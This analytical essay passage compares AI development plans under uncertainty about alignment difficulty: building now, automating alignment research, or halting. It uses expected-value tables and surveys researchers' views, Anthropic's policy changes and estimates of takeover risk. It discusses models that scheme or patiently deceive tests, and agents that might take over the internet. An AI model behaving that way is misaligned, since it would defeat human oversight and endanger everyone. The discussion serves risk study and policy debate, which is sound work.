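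The writer thinks using AI to do the research would be less worrying if alignment were easy, but people would still be relying on an untried method, and failure would be fatal. Even if alignment were easy and present methods carried over to superintelligence, the writer would put the chance of extinction from misaligned AI at 10%.

*How Hard a Problem is Alignment?* estimates that making steam engines safe took 15,000 to 30,000 person-years of work over about 200 years. Most of that was boiler inspection rather than research, and thousands of AI agents might supply as much labour in a year. But engineers learned much of what they knew from boiler explosions, and more labour can't replace that kind of learning if the first failure of a superintelligent AI kills everyone.

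The forum argument shows that the difficulty of a problem is separate from the number of attempts people get at it. It is less convincing about how much each new model will surprise its developers. A vehicle is obviously different from a pump, whereas the gradual progress Christiano expects would bring smaller surprises. Holden Karnofsky's 2023 essay *Success without dignity* is also more hopeful. He thought AI of roughly human ability might be easy to align, or extremely hard. If it was easy, aligned systems could greatly outnumber misaligned ones and help people deal with them.

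Boaz Barak takes an intermediate view in *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026). He finds that more capable models are also better aligned by several measures, but that alignment isn't improving fast enough to match the rising stakes. For instance, if a new model misbehaves half as often but each failure does ten times as much damage, the expected harm is five times as large.

### Three plans compared

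This example uses invented numbers to show how a planner might choose without knowing how hard alignment is. Suppose alignment has a 30% chance of being easy, a 40% chance of being hard and a 30% chance of being beyond people's present abilities. The table gives the chance that each plan produces a safe superintelligence.

| Plan | Easy (30%) | Hard (40%) | Out of reach (30%) | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
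| Build now | 90% | 30% | 0% | 39% |
| Automate alignment research first | 95% | 50% | 5% | 50% |
| A halt that holds | 95% | 80% | 40% | 72.5% |

The overall figure for building now is 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.39, and the others are calculated the same way. A halt can succeed even when alignment is beyond people's present ability, because it gives them time to become more capable.

A halt might not hold, however. If it fails, suppose that companies go straight back to building. If *h* is the chance that it holds, trying to halt succeeds with probability

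0.725*h* + 0.39(1 − *h*) = 0.39 + 0.335*h*

This is more than 0.5 if *h* is above about one third, so a planner who thinks a halt has a 20% chance of holding should automate the research first, and one who thinks it has a 50% chance should try to halt.

The next table changes one assumption at a time.

| What changes | Automating first succeeds | A halt is better if its chance of holding is above |
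|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 50% | 33% |
| Automating succeeds 70% of the time when alignment is hard | 58% | 57% |
| Automating succeeds 30% of the time when alignment is hard | 42% | 9% |
| Easy, hard and out of reach have chances of 60%, 30% and 10% | 72.5% | 43% |
| Easy, hard and out of reach have chances of 10%, 30% and 60% | 27.5% | 24% |
| A failed halt leaves a 30% chance of success | 50% | 47% |

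The chances of success vary enormously with the difficulty, but the choice of plan changes less than one might expect. An optimist and a pessimist about alignment could both favour a halt if they thought it had a 50% chance of holding. They would be more likely to disagree if only one of them trusted automated research. In *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, the pseudonymous critic CA23 (2026) distrusts it partly because a company that plans to use its lead over competitors for automated alignment research needs a long enough lead, and CA23 expects Anthropic's to be less than a month.

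People disagree about the last row of the table. Mowshowitz's *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused* discusses an essay in which the blogger Scott Alexander criticises calls to "stop unilaterally and raise awareness" (SURA). Alexander supports a global pause but doubts it will happen. If it doesn't, he wants the people who build superintelligence to care about alignment, and he worries that SURA would persuade the ones who do care to resign.

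Mowshowitz replies that anyone helping to build something that might kill everyone needs a very good reason not to stop. He also thinks public resignations obviously work as warnings. In terms of the example, he expects resignations to raise the chance of a halt, while Alexander expects them to lower the chance of success if there is no halt.

The example also assumes that people who try to halt and fail lose the chance to automate the research first. If they could still automate it first, trying to halt would be better, however small the chance that the halt would hold. Lifland (2026), of the forecasting group AI Futures Project, proposes something close to this in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*. He wants the United States to pause AI research and development as soon as possible and then negotiate a slowdown with China. America would resume only if the talks failed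 and China seemed determined to race, and then as slowly as it could without losing. The plan depends on whether America could safely lose part of its lead during the talks.

Greenblatt (2025), in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, ranks five plans by how much political will they need. He estimates the risk of an AI takeover at 7% under the most demanding plan and 75% if there is almost no dedicated effort. But he thinks people should mostly work on the two plans just above the least demanding one, in which a company's own staff and leaders do much of the work, because he considers how likely each plan is to get the support it needs as well as how well it would work.

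### Measuring the difficulty first

Some researchers think people should find out how hard alignment is before trying to solve it. One essay on an online forum measures the difficulty as an "alignment tax". This is the number of years humanity would take to build AGI if it waited until it was more than 95% confident of safety, divided by the number of years it will take otherwise. If AGI is ten years away, a tax of 1.5 means it would take fifteen years instead. The writer thought the leading laboratories' views implied a tax of about 1.1 to 1.5, while many researchers at places such as MIRI thought a tax of 2 or more quite likely.

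The writer argues that it may be much easier to discover that alignment is hard than to solve it. Researchers could turn each side's intuitions into predictions about present systems, or try to produce the feared failures in small models. But these tests would miss any failure that appears only in superhuman systems, and some people expect alignment to be hard in large part because such failures are possible.

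The example suggests that the main benefit of measuring the difficulty would be to persuade other people. Suppose a halt has a 20% chance of holding. The best plan is then to automate first, which has a 50% chance of success. A planner who privately learned the exact difficulty would change plans only if alignment was out of reach, which would raise the overall chance of success only to 50.9%. If the evidence also convinced governments, and raised the chance that a halt would hold to 60% whenever alignment was hard or out of reach, the overall chance of success would be about 60%. Hubinger gives a similar reason for building models with deliberate flaws. Even when this doesn't reveal a solution, it can show the rest of the world that the hard problems are real.

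### Signals for changing plan

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) describes two observations that changed his plan. AI had been speeding up the development of more AI since roughly the summer of 2026, and the Hugging Face incident then convinced him that a more capable group of agents, no better aligned, could do catastrophic damage. In 2023 he had seen little point in a pause, because he thought studying alignment on the models of the day would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria, but by September 2026 he thought even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

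A useful signal is much more likely to appear in one scenario than in another. Good behaviour in ordinary tests is a weak signal, because a patiently deceptive model would behave well too. Suppose models pass a test 95% of the time if alignment is easy and 85% of the time if it is out of reach. A pass then multiplies the odds that alignment is easy rather than out of reach by only about 1.1, while a failure divides those odds by three.

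Other results should influence a planner more. If researchers predicted that a method would keep working on a much stronger model, and it did, that would be a reason to continue. So would evidence that reviewers could still find deliberately hidden flaws as models improved. If methods that worked on one model regularly failed on the next, or if researchers found a model's hidden aims only by examining its internal workings, the case for a halt would be much stronger.

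Researchers have already changed their minds about present systems. *Thinking about reasoning models made me less worried about scheming* lowers the estimated chance of scheming from about 25% to about 15% for the first AIs that could make alignment research ten times faster. The estimate for vastly superhuman AI hardly changed. Opinions can also shift quickly in either direction. Leike's worries in early 2025 led him to write an internal memo that he admits, in *Alignment is not solved*, "didn't age well".

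In *How will we update about scheming?*, Greenblatt (2025) estimates a roughly 25% chance that the first AIs able to replace top human experts are scheming. He thinks it is just as important to ask in advance how much later evidence will change that estimate. If no likely observation would change it much before companies build those AIs, waiting for better evidence amounts to choosing to continue development.

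Warnings may also come too late. Anthropic said in 2023 that signs of a pessimistic scenario might appear suddenly and be hard to spot. At level 8 or above on the ten-level scale, there may be no useful warning. In September 2026, Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a group of agents could be capable of taking over the entire internet.

A company can commit in advance to stop if it sees certain warnings, so that it doesn't have to decide under pressure. Anthropic used to have such commitments, but its current Responsible Scaling Policy doesn't commit it to slow down or stop on its own if it can't show that the risk is acceptable. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* includes this change in a list of criticisms. Amodei answered the critics with a list of his own, which includes delaying the release of Claude Mythos. According to *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the company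 now promises a safety roadmap and a risk report every three to six months, but it can change the policy at any time. In August 2026 it raised its assessment of the risk that its models would go out of control from "very low" to "low", and in September it called for slower progress. The company appears to respond to evidence, but nobody outside it can say what evidence would make it stop.

Short delays may achieve little. Amodei wants the law to require companies to wait 60 to 90 days before they use a much more capable model to improve later ones. Lifland projects that this would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months. Anthropic is trying a 14-day wait, which Lifland expects would delay full automation by about two weeks if the company kept it up. He estimates that postponing a training run by six weeks, while other research continues, would delay dangerous abilities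 by only two or three days. These are middle estimates from a very uncertain model. Lifland thinks a delay of many years is necessary.

### The costs of delay

*On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (Carlsmith, 2026) argues that people should at least "build the brakes", meaning develop the ability to halt AI development even if they haven't decided to halt it. Carlsmith works at Anthropic but speaks only for himself. Governments could start by tracking specialised chips, since training and running leading systems takes huge numbers of them. Building the ability to halt would require far less sacrifice than halting, and without it the most alarming evidence might arrive when nobody could act on it.

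It would be harder to maintain a halt, because research on better training methods is difficult to detect. If such research halved the computing power needed for a given ability every year, then after ten years a hidden data centre with a thousandth of the original computing power would be enough. If people obeyed the halt but kept improving their methods, AI could also advance very suddenly when the halt ended, before society had adapted. Carlsmith adds that an international body would eventually have to decide which systems were safe enough to build, and he doubts that it could do so without countries sharing technical secrets.

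He also worries that a halt could concentrate power in the few institutions that controlled AI, or benefit authoritarian governments that cheated. A badly run halt could turn the public against later safety measures without making anyone safer. People would also go without the benefits of safe superintelligence during the halt, a loss that dominates Bostrom's timing model.

The comparison of the three plans left out these costs. If a halt held but reduced the value of eventual success by a fifth, its score would fall from 72.5% to 58%. Trying to halt would then be better than automating first only if the halt had at least a 58% chance of holding, rather than 33%. With a reduction of more than about 31%, automating first would be better even if the halt were certain to hold.
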